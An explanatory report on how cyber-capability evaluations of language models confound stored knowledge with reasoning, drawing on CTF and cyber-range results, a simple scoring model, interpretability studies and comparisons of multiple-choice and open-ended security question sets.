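# Separating what a language model knows from how well it reasons in evaluations of cyber capability

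## What do knowledge and reasoning mean in a test of cyber skill?

An evaluation of cyber capability tests how well an AI system can attack or defend computers. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text and can, with the right software, run commands on a machine. Developers run such evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and security firms run their own. The result is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly or exercises it solved.

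A model may reach a correct answer by reproducing a solution from its training data, by applying facts it knows to a new case, or by working out facts it lacks from the material it is given. The score is the same in each case, but anyone acting on it needs to know which occurred. A model that relies on remembered solutions is likely to do badly against software newer than its training data, while one that lacks facts but uses them well may improve a great deal when given a manual.

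### Where a model's facts come from

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a model gets its general information in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and when it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its processing units. Whatever the model retains from its training data is stored in these strengths, called weights, and not in a separate file of facts that an evaluator could open and count.

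Stored knowledge here means the facts, concepts and procedures that a model can produce from its weights, without being given them or looking them up. This knowledge has a cutoff, a date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model may therefore know a lot about a flaw published three years ago and nothing about one published last week.

A model can also get facts while it is in use. Its input, or context, is the text it works from when it answers: the question, any documents the user attaches, search results, and the model's own output so far. Whatever an evaluator, a user or a search tool puts there is supplied knowledge. Some tests deliberately supply a lot of it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how a Chinese model did on one such test, ExploitBench. The model receives a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker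 can use) and has to develop a complete attack from it, so finding the flaw doesn't count toward the score.

Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text roughly the size of a short word. Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and the tokens in those steps are called reasoning tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to this technique, which uses extra computing power when the model answers. Evaluators usually set a reasoning budget, which is the number of tokens a model may use for thinking and acting before they stop it.

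An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a store of notes. It issues a command, reads the result, and issues another. Developers use the term "scaffolding" for the code that connects the model to its tools. Most serious cyber tests now evaluate agents.

### Question sets and hands-on tasks

Cyber evaluations come in two main kinds. The older and cheaper kind is the question set, a long list of questions, usually multiple-choice, that a program can mark. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the field, lists several, including CyberMetric, whose 10,000 questions come from a range of authoritative sources.

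In a hands-on task, the model has to do something to a computer system, and the evaluator checks whether it worked. The most common form is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, which security people devised for their own training and competitions. The organiser builds a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a string of characters, the flag, inside it. A player solves the challenge by recovering the flag. Marking is simple, which is one reason developers like CTFs. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) used them to show how fast the company's models were improving. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The two percentages alone don't show whether the later model knew more security facts, made better use of the same facts, or made fewer mistakes with its tools.

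Two kinds of public text make such scores harder to interpret. Players who solve a CTF challenge often publish a write-up explaining how they did it. The security industry also keeps a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, the CVE list, which gives each flaw its own identifier, and people write extensively about the flaws it lists. Both kinds of text are on the open web, where developers gather training data, so a test item or its solution may already be in the model's weights. Evaluators call this problem contamination.

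Larger hands-on tests use a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI for short, describes its ranges as simulated networks that experts build, with hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in a chain of attack steps. The security firm Irregular keeps a small and a large format side by side. As Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains, its "atomic" challenges are well-scoped single tasks, while its scenarios require a full attack from end to end, with planning, adaptation and recovery from failures on the way. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once and averaged 59% on the scenarios. (The two figures are not on the same scale, since "at least once" is a lenient way to count.)

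The hardest range that AISI has reported on so far is called Zero Energy. Unusually for a range, its builders planted no route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent starts with a connection to a fictional company's network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI ran all three models without internet access.

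With no planted route there was no write-up of the range to remember, and with no internet there was nothing to look up. It would still be a mistake to file Zero Energy under pure reasoning. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relates, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned across systems, and in doing so they drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. Those are large bodies of stored knowledge. The older model's failures are just as hard to read, since it may have lacked a fact about some Windows service, or held every fact and never put them together. (A fault in the range's router also gave the models more access at the outset than AISI had intended, so the successes are somewhat easier than the design suggests.)

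### Telling a fact from an inference

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much information is transformed between question and answer. Knowledge retrieval is identifying or recalling relevant information with little or no change to it. Reasoning is deriving information by composing or transforming what is available, through operations such as inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. This report uses nearly the same definitions, with recall meaning producing a stored fact or solution more or less as it stands, and reasoning meaning deriving something new over intermediate steps. Reasoning here also includes choosing what to do next, because agents have to do so much of it.

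Knowledge and reasoning here describe what a task requires, which may or may not correspond to anything inside the model. Wang and colleagues place tasks on a continuum between the two, since most tasks require both.

An invented case from defensive work shows how closely knowledge and reasoning can mix. At 14:12, a company's monitoring software raises an alert that someone has logged in remotely to a Windows server with an accountant's account, from an address in Singapore. An agent must decide whether there is an intruder and what to do.

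The model first has to read the log, which requires only factual knowledge. Windows records a failed login as event 4625 and a successful one as event 4624. Nobody could deduce those meanings from the digits, so the model must either have learned them in training or look them up.

The log also shows that the accountant logged in from her desk in Leeds at 13:40. She could not have travelled between Leeds and Singapore in thirty-two minutes, so either somebody else has her password or her own traffic is routed through a relay in Singapore, as happens with some privacy services. This step takes hardly any security knowledge. It requires comparing two times and two places and considering that there might be an innocent explanation. The company's records of its own relay service would show which explanation is right, but whoever is investigating has to decide to look for them.

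In the ten minutes before the alert, the Singapore address also made one failed login attempt on each of forty other accounts. A model whose training data covered "password spraying", in which an intruder tries one common password against many accounts, may name the pattern at once. A model without the term could still infer that an intruder was at work, because a forgetful employee mistypes her own password several times and does not try forty colleagues' accounts. The two models might write the same sentence in their reports, one by recall and the other by reasoning, and an evaluator who marks that sentence will give both the point.

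The agent then has to decide whether to lock the account or wait. Locking it shuts the intruder out, but it also warns the intruder that someone has noticed, and it may shut the accountant out on the day she pays the wages. Waiting allows time to collect evidence but leaves the intruder inside. No fact determines which choice is better, so the agent has to weigh these effects. It also has to take its steps in the right order. Resetting the server and copying the logs are both sensible, but resetting the server first destroys the evidence.

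Question sets rarely test these last steps. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the research arm of the security vendor SentinelOne, makes this criticism of CyberSOCEval, Meta's test for models that do the work of a security operations centre. The test includes no triage of several alerts at once, no follow-up questions and no search for the right log, and the model never has to decide when to stop and escalate. SentinelOne has an interest in saying that the work is harder than an exam, but anyone can check this criticism against the test's format.

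### Two more ingredients of a score

A model may know the right fact and choose the right next step but still fail because its command contains a typing error, or because the output is too long for its context and the important line is lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, mentions that a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's entire task. Newer agents seem more reliable. Help Net Security notes that the ones that solved Zero Energy built and repaired some of their own tools. But the ability to carry out actions still affects the score separately from knowledge and reasoning. That ability also depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and budget an evaluator uses to try to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes the score too low.

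A model's score also depends on its willingness to comply. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a capability test counts a refusal as a failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which are attempts to get past a model's restrictions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If the same requests were used as a test of skill, Astra could score at most 8.5%, however able it was. Sol would attempt 41% of the requests and could beat Astra by solving just over a fifth of those, even though Astra is the stronger model in all three of Irregular's test suites.

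This is why AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. The institute adds that its results therefore do not describe the publicly available versions of the models.

### An early statement of the problem

In 2024 Jeffrey Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Samuel Perl, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), published a white paper with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*. OpenAI had approached the SEI in 2023 to better understand the safety of its models. According to the university's account of the paper, *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*, the researchers were concerned that discussion of what a model could do in any profession tended to revolve around exam questions. One preliminary study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo,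 already an old model, did extremely well on a common exam for penetration testers, the people whom companies pay to break into their systems, but it was unclear what to conclude from that result.

Perl, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether a model that holds a great many facts can apply them properly and in the right sequence, and whether it can handle tradeoffs. In the example of the accountant's login, copying the logs before resetting the server is a matter of sequence, and deciding whether to lock the account now or watch for another hour is a tradeoff.

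The paper's answer was to test models on the same kinds of knowledge one would test in a human operator. Theoretical knowledge is foundational, textbook information. Practical knowledge is shown by solving self-contained problems, such as CTF challenges. Applied knowledge is shown by achieving higher-level objectives in open-ended situations, and a range such as Zero Energy comes close to that. Other groups have sorted their tests in similar ways. *CS-Eval* (2024), a bilingual question set covering 42 categories of cybersecurity, has levels called knowledge, ability and application. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into 345 points that an expert should know, and distinguishes what takes memorisation (the status codes that web servers return) from what takes understanding (the SSL encryption protocol) or practice with a tool (Wireshark,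 which records network traffic).

These schemes classify tasks, not the way a model completes them. A model can solve a "practical" challenge by recalling a write-up, and it can answer a "theoretical" exam question by eliminating options that contradict one another, which is a kind of reasoning. The white paper's ladder is useful for deciding what to test, but it cannot explain a score by itself.

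The researchers recognized part of this difficulty. OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* reproduces the institute's summary of the paper's 14 recommendations, several of which address it. Models train on vulnerability feeds and CVE websites, which can make some tasks artificially easy. Changes in wording, order or names that would barely affect a human can dramatically change a model's performance, so evaluators should include such changes in their tests. A model that succeeds at a subtask may still fail at the whole task. For example, it may spot the flaw in a single function but be poor at finding flaws in a real web application whose source code it cannot see. Because results vary with prompting and with the computing power available during the test, evaluators should estimate a best and a worst case.

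Carnegie Mellon University wrote in the paper that there was no tooling to generate enough practical and applied scenarios or to let a model interact with a running system. Agents now routinely work on running systems, but the shortage of scenarios has eased much less. The university called for thousands or even millions of questions per evaluation, while the strongest result on Zero Energy is based on 12 runs against one network.

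### The same score from two different models

A little algebra makes the ambiguity exact. The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real model. Suppose that every task in a test turns on one key fact. Let $k$ be the share of tasks whose key fact the model holds in its weights, $a$ its success rate on tasks where it holds the fact, and $b$ its success rate where it does not. Its score is then

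$$S = ka + (1-k)b.$$

Model A has read widely and reasons indifferently. Model B has large gaps and makes good use of what it has.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of key facts held, $k$ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Success rate with the fact, $a$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Success rate without it, $b$ | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Score on the ordinary test | 37% | 37% |
| Score with every fact supplied | 40% | 70% |
| Score with no fact available | 10% | 15% |

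The sum is 0.36 + 0.01 for A and 0.28 + 0.09 for B. Both come to 0.37, so an evaluator who has only the ordinary test would rank the models as equals. With a complete handbook, A gains 3 points and B gains 33. The gain is $(1-k)(a-b)$, the share of missing facts times how much a fact helps, and both factors are larger for B. On tasks about software that neither model has seen, A's score falls by 27 points and B's by 22.

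The formula also shows which improvement would raise each score more. Raising $a$ by ten points, through better reasoning, adds nine points to A's score but only four to B's, because B less often has the fact it needs to reason with. Raising $k$ by ten points adds three points to A's score and five and a half to B's.

A single score $S$ is not enough to determine $k$, $a$ and $b$. A second run with the facts supplied gives $a$, and $k$ can be no larger than $S/a$. For B this limit is 0.37/0.7, or about 53%, so B lacks the key fact in at least 47% of the tasks. For A the limit is 92.5%. To calculate $k$ itself, the evaluator also needs $b$, which is hard to measure because a fact can't simply be removed from a model's weights. The obvious substitute is to use tasks about things that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

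This model is crude. It treats $a$ and $b$ as measures of reasoning, but in practice they also reflect clumsiness with tools and refusals. It assumes that tasks whose facts a language model holds are no easier than the others, though well-documented problems may well be easier. It also allows each task only one key fact. If a task needs five, and a language model holds each independently with probability $k$, then A has all five on 59% of tasks and B on 1%. With $a$ and $b$ as before, A now scores 28% and B 16%, so the earlier tie depended partly on assuming one key fact per task. Long hands-on tasks need many facts, so gaps in stored knowledge lower scores more there than in a quiz.

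The remaining assumption is that a supplied fact works like a remembered one. A supplied fact can help less. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that models sometimes fall back on what is in their weights even when the input contains all they need, in which case B would not reach 70%. It can also help more, because an evaluator who supplies the one fact that matters also reveals which fact matters, whereas an investigator looking into a suspicious login with a thousand-page manual would have to find the relevant page.

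## Can the two be separated inside a language model?

The formula for a model's score treats the share of facts the model holds and its success in using them as separate quantities. If a language model kept its facts in one part of its network and reasoned in another, an evaluator could in principle examine each part directly instead of inferring both from test scores. Several research groups have looked for such a division, using questions on science, geography, mathematics and general knowledge rather than cyber tasks. Their findings apply to security only if models handle security facts much as they handle facts in those subjects.

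### Where a division might lie

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component gathers information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward component then transforms the information at each position. Wang and colleagues, who place tasks on a continuum from retrieval to reasoning, cite earlier experiments that suggested some specialisation. In these experiments, feed-forward components in the lower and middle layers often supported factual associations, while the upper layers mattered for some arithmetic and multi-step problems. Wang and colleagues treat this specialisation as a hypothesis to test. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) also says it is unclear whether recall and reasoning share mechanisms, and proposes to look for specialisation in whole layers, attention heads (the units that make up the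 attention component) and single neurons.

Other researchers look for a "direction". A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed weighting that combines them into a single reading. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction governs the interplay of reasoning and memorisation, and it accepts that one direction can distinguish reasoning inputs from factual-recall inputs. This is evidence of some internal difference, but that difference may come from the inputs rather than from how the model processes them. For example, a reading that is high for algebra problems and low for trivia might reflect two kinds of processing or just the vocabulary of algebra.

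### Activity inside the model on 24 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues sorted 24 benchmarks (standard test sets) by what most of their questions require. Eight are "knowledge-centric", such as medical exam questions and music trivia, and sixteen are "reasoning-centric", such as competition mathematics and logic problems. The labels are approximate, since GPQA, a set of hard science questions in the reasoning group, also requires a lot of domain knowledge.

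They then fed the questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion weights, and recorded its activity before it produced any answer. One measure was attention entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of the model's attention that falls on token $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

which is low when a few tokens get nearly all the attention and high when the attention is spread out. The other measure was activation sparsity, the share of numbers in a layer's output that lie within 0.01 of zero.

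Sparsity in the lowest layers varied between benchmarks but didn't separate the two groups. The mathematics tests fell in the middle of the range, the lowest values came from both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .19). When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the benchmarks became more alike and their order changed a lot, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 between the old order and the new. Much of the apparent difference between tasks therefore came from how the question text ended.

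They also measured attention entropy while the model wrote its answers on three of the benchmarks. It fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones, whether the questions tested science facts, mathematics or logic. These fluctuations might therefore help to detect errors, but they can't separate recall from reasoning.

Probing gave the clearest contrast. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal state. Wang and colleagues used probes to predict the correct multiple-choice option before the model started writing, testing three models on two factual benchmarks and two logic and mathematics benchmarks. On the factual benchmarks, the probe became more accurate through the middle and later layers. On the logic and mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy stayed close to that of always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen. This is roughly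 what one would expect if a model can retrieve a fact while reading the question but has to work out a derivation as it writes.

In Qwen, the probe's lead over the guessing baseline was not much smaller on the logic benchmark (18 percentage points) than on one of the factual benchmarks (22 points), though it was 69 points on the other factual benchmark. The researchers also didn't disable or alter any part of the network, so they claim only associations, not causes.

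Prompting also affected the two kinds of task differently. Wang and colleagues told 16 models to reason step by step. Reasoning scores rose in 14 of them, with a median gain of 3.6 points, while knowledge scores rose in 9, with a median gain of 0.1 points that chance could easily explain. Step-by-step prompting thus seemed to help with reasoning but not knowledge, though the format of the knowledge tests matters here, since all eight benchmarks let the model choose from listed options or answer yes or no.

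### The same fact in different question formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models, like databases, return the same fact however the question is asked. They took 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the cities where companies have their headquarters, and tested a model on each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false.

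Their first experiment followed two OLMo models through training, because the developers of OLMo publish copies of the model saved along the way. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first saved copy that reliably gets fact $f$ right in format $t$. Let $E(f,\bar t)$ be the first that gets it right in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first that is competent in format $t$ at all, meaning that it gets at least a quarter of the facts right there. If every format draws on one shared store, then

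$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

Suppose a model first answers "Paris" to an open question at copy 40 and becomes competent at multiple choice at copy 55. If both formats draw on the same stored knowledge, it should get Paris right in multiple choice by copy 55.

This prediction failed for the 7-billion-weight model in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-and-format pairs that could test it. The failure rate for the 32-billion-weight model was 50.3%. It fell to 33.5% under a stricter threshold for "reliably", though on a smaller sample.

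When a model had first shown a fact by producing the answer itself, the fact appeared on time in other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. When it had first shown the fact by choosing among options or judging a statement, the range was 3% to 42%. Both ranges exclude true-or-false judgement as the second format, where rates were higher. This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the failures, which is that a faint association may be enough for a model to pick Paris out of four cities but too weak for it to produce the name without options.

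The second experiment avoids that objection because it used only facts the models got right in every format tested. Elhelo and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a small set of neurons and attention heads for one fact in one format. Switching the set off had to destroy the answer, and copying its activity into a prompt with the country's name blanked out had to restore it. Neither step was supposed to affect other facts, or the same fact in other formats. They found such sets in all four models. In one model, for questions about countries' official languages, switching off a set cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format and by no more than 8% elsewhere.

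The procedure penalised sets of parameters that affected other formats, so it would tend to find separable sets if they existed. A model may also store facts in parameters shared across formats. Elhelo and colleagues do not establish how many sets of parameters encode any one fact.

A model that fails a question in one format may still know the fact. It might give the wrong number when an evaluator asks which event Windows records for a failed login, yet read event 4625 correctly in a log. A correct answer can also overstate what a model knows. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", median accuracy fell by 34.6 points, whereas adding "none of the above" as one more wrong option lowered it by only 1.2 points. Many correct answers had evidently depended on seeing the right option, which a model would not have in a list during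 an intrusion. The share of facts a model holds, $k$ in the earlier formula, therefore depends on how the facts are tested, and an evaluator has to measure it in the form in which the task will need them.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined how often models store facts that they can't produce. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two that followed the order of the source text (where did the band Oasis play its first gig?) and two that reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

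The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking first. The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones for almost every model, but not in multiple choice.

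The definitions account for some of this gap, since a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in either of two contexts, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Facts from Wikipedia are also relatively likely to be stored, because developers tend to include it in training data. A detail from a small vendor's security bulletin may not be in the weights at all.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking before answering mostly helped models recall facts they had already stored. Models trained to think this way recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

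Surprisingly, thinking helps even with a question like the one about Oasis, where there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why by comparing the same models with thinking on and off. They measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. Thinking raised that chance for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in one case. It helped no more on questions marked as needing several steps than on simple ones, although few questions were marked that way.

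Part of the benefit came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original, and accuracy still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first set, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

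However, filler never helped as much as real thinking, and most of the remaining benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while thinking. Gemini-2.5-Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking off, which recovered most of the gain.

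The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the preceding thinking was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

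Elhelo and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on models' parameters. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, they switched off the parameters they had found for a fact in a given format. Accuracy fell by between 20% and 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step. When they switched off another format's parameters instead, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by between 11% and 31% for step-by-step ones. Reasoning step by step seems to let a model reach a fact through other formats.

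These results seem to conflict with the finding that step-by-step prompts barely changed knowledge scores. The benchmarks may explain this, since a multiple-choice question already contains the answer and leaves the model less to recall. The difference in models may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues mostly prompted small general-purpose models, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used models trained to think before answering. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that such models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve it.

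So a model does not always derive something new when it produces what developers call reasoning tokens. If it solves more tasks when allowed to think longer, it may have derived more or remembered more. In the formula, thinking can raise $k$ as well as $a$, the success rate when the model has the fact.

### Disabling one ability at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out what benchmarks require by damaging models selectively. They defined ten abilities, among them long-term knowledge recall, deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had an OpenAI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight $\theta_j$ they then estimated its importance to an ability as

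$$I_j \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|,$$

where $L$ is the model's error on that ability's questions. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They set the top 1.024% of feed-forward weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score of ability $a$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{P_b - P_b^{(a)}}{P_b - C_b},$$

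with $P_b$ the original accuracy, $P_b^{(a)}$ the accuracy after the damage and $C_b$ the accuracy of random guessing. If a model scores 75% on a four-option test and 70% after the damage, it has lost 5 of its 50 points above chance, and the score is 0.10.

Some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, are as follows.

| Benchmark | Long-term knowledge | Deductive reasoning | Quantitative reasoning | Spatial reasoning |
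|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 0.091 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| NQ-Open (open factual questions) | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.094 |
| LogiQA (logic from given premises) | −0.010 | 0.019 | −0.003 | 0.006 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0.266 | 0.047 | 0.227 | 0.130 |

Removing the "knowledge" weights hurt performance on arithmetic problems more than removing the "quantitative" weights did. Performance on factual questions fell slightly more without the "spatial" weights than without the "knowledge" weights. On LogiQA, where the premises contain everything needed to answer, the model did marginally better without its knowledge weights. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that their labels are a poor guide to which ones they test.

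The results could also mean that the weights don't correspond neatly to the abilities. In the researchers' two checks, ten volunteers matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time, and the models stayed fluent as long as the damage was confined to feed-forward weights. Neither check compared damaging the chosen weights with damaging an equal number picked at random, so an unknown part of each score may reflect general damage.

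The paper's numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. It reports that accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 17.9% to 12.0% when the model lost the weights for contextual recall (finding details in a supplied passage). The formula gives a score of about 0.33 for that drop, but the listed score is 0.088. The table is better evidence that each kind of damage affects several benchmarks than of how much any benchmark depends on any ability.

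### What an evaluator can still vary

None of this establishes a clean internal division between knowledge and reasoning. Even if there were one, most outside evaluators couldn't use it, because looking for it requires a model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models seldom release. The largest model in which Elhelo and colleagues switched off weights had 27 billion of them.

An evaluator without access to the weights can still change the test conditions. Supplying the facts, or choosing tasks from after the knowledge cutoff, works however the model stores its facts, although a model tested on new software still has general knowledge of how such software works. Allowing more or less thinking changes both $k$ and $a$, so the result is hard to interpret on its own. It is easier to interpret when the input already contains the facts, because the model then has less to recall and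 any remaining gain from more thinking is more likely to come from reasoning.

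## Does a high score on security questions predict success at security tasks?

The easiest way to estimate $k$, the share of key facts a model knows, is to ask it questions. Evaluators have assembled tens of thousands of security questions, and the leading models now answer most of them correctly. But studies that compare these scores with what agents can do on real systems find only a loose link, so evaluators still need cyber ranges. These studies mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025, and the link is loose partly because of how the tests work.

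### How evaluators build a question set

Some questions in CTIBench, a question set on threat intelligence, are simple tests of recall. Stanford AIMS Lab lists one that asks for the identifier of "System Information Discovery" in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The options are four consecutive numbers. Reasoning can't identify the right one, so a model that hasn't memorised it can only guess. The solve rate for this question is 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

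Other questions require more than a lookup. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of security tests, includes a second part of CTIBench, CTI-RCM, which requires a model to interpret threat data and connect pieces of it. According to *KaliBench* (2026), most security question sets measure recall and "static reasoning" but not operational behaviour. A model answering questions doesn't run commands, read their results or have to keep track of a task over fifty steps. Poor tool use therefore doesn't lower its score, but the score doesn't separate knowledge from short chains of reasoning.

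Writing thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a language model do it. For *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 11,743 multiple-choice questions from textbooks, documentation and tutorials, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. They removed near-duplicates and had people with security expertise answer the remaining 11,468 without seeing the source material. About 15% of the questions had a problem. In 384 of them the answer marked as right was wrong, in 298 more than one option was right, and in 216 the wrong options were too obviously wrong. Checking and correcting the questions took 772 hours of work and left 11,050.

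### The same questions with and without options

Researchers have also measured how much the answer options contribute to a score. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, built CTFKnow to test the technical knowledge that CTF challenges require, separately from reasoning and tool use. They collected more than 10,000 write-ups from over 700 competitions held in the previous five years and kept the 1,084 that were at least 30 lines long, described the challenge, and did not depend on images or outside links.

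GPT-4 then extracted up to two "knowledge points" from each write-up. A knowledge point is a scenario, a method that works in it, and an example of the input an attacker would send. A model from another developer, DeepSeek, compared each knowledge point with its write-up and discarded those that did not fully match. GPT-4 turned the rest into multiple-choice questions, with the scenario in the question and either the method or the example as the correct answer. After another round of filtering, 1,996 questions remained. Two of the researchers checked 323 of them by hand and found slight inaccuracies in two questions.

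To make an open-ended version of each question, the researchers deleted the options and changed "which of the below" to "what". GPT-4-Turbo marked the answers, counting one as correct only if it would achieve the same effect as the reference answer without modification.

| | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83% | 50.70% | 37.1 |
| Llama-3-70b | 86.52% | 36.82% | 49.7 |
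| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.87% | 51.90% | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.21% | 35.37% | 43.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.16% | 30.36% | 48.8 |
| Five undergraduate CTF players (sample of questions) | 63.33% | 32.66% | 30.7 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and, unlike most leading models now, none of them reasons at length before answering. The percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the change in ranking is still instructive. Llama answered 13 more questions correctly than GPT-4-Turbo when given options, but 301 fewer without them. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice results would have called the two models equal.

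### What the options contribute

Ji and colleagues conclude that the models had mastered most of the technical knowledge but were poor at matching it to particular scenarios. I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two versions of a question differ only in their options. Both describe the scenario, so a model has to match its knowledge to the scenario in either version.

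Blind guessing explains little of the fall. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $c$ of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its score with options is

$$S = c + \frac{1-c}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{4S-1}{3}.$$

For GPT-4o, $c$ is 83.8%. That is four points below its raw score, and the fall was 37 points.

Partial knowledge explains more of the difference between the two versions. If each model can answer with options everything it can answer without them, then GPT-4o also chose correctly on about 75% of the questions it failed in the open version, and Llama on about 79%. Ruling out two options and guessing between the other two would give only 50%. Seeing the right option may have helped the models retrieve methods they had stored but couldn't produce unaided, much like the Wikipedia facts that models stored but couldn't recall directly.

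The right option may also have stood out. In the sample question that Ji and colleagues print, the right option chains four commands, while the wrong ones use one or two. In such questions, the right option comes from a working solution, whereas GPT-4 invented the wrong ones. The researchers describe checking whether the marked answer was accurate, but not whether the wrong options were plausible.

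Strict marking also lowers the open-ended scores. A model that names the right method but makes a slip in its example gets no credit, although the slip may have nothing to do with knowledge or with matching it to the scenario. The students' scores also fell by about half when the options were removed, even though the researchers marked their answers by hand, so a large fall is evidently not unique to language models.

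One result fits the researchers' interpretation better. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the open-ended questions from the easiest challenges, but only about 45% of those from the hardest. These questions all had the same format, so format can't explain the decline. However, hard challenges may also depend on rarer facts, so the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer.

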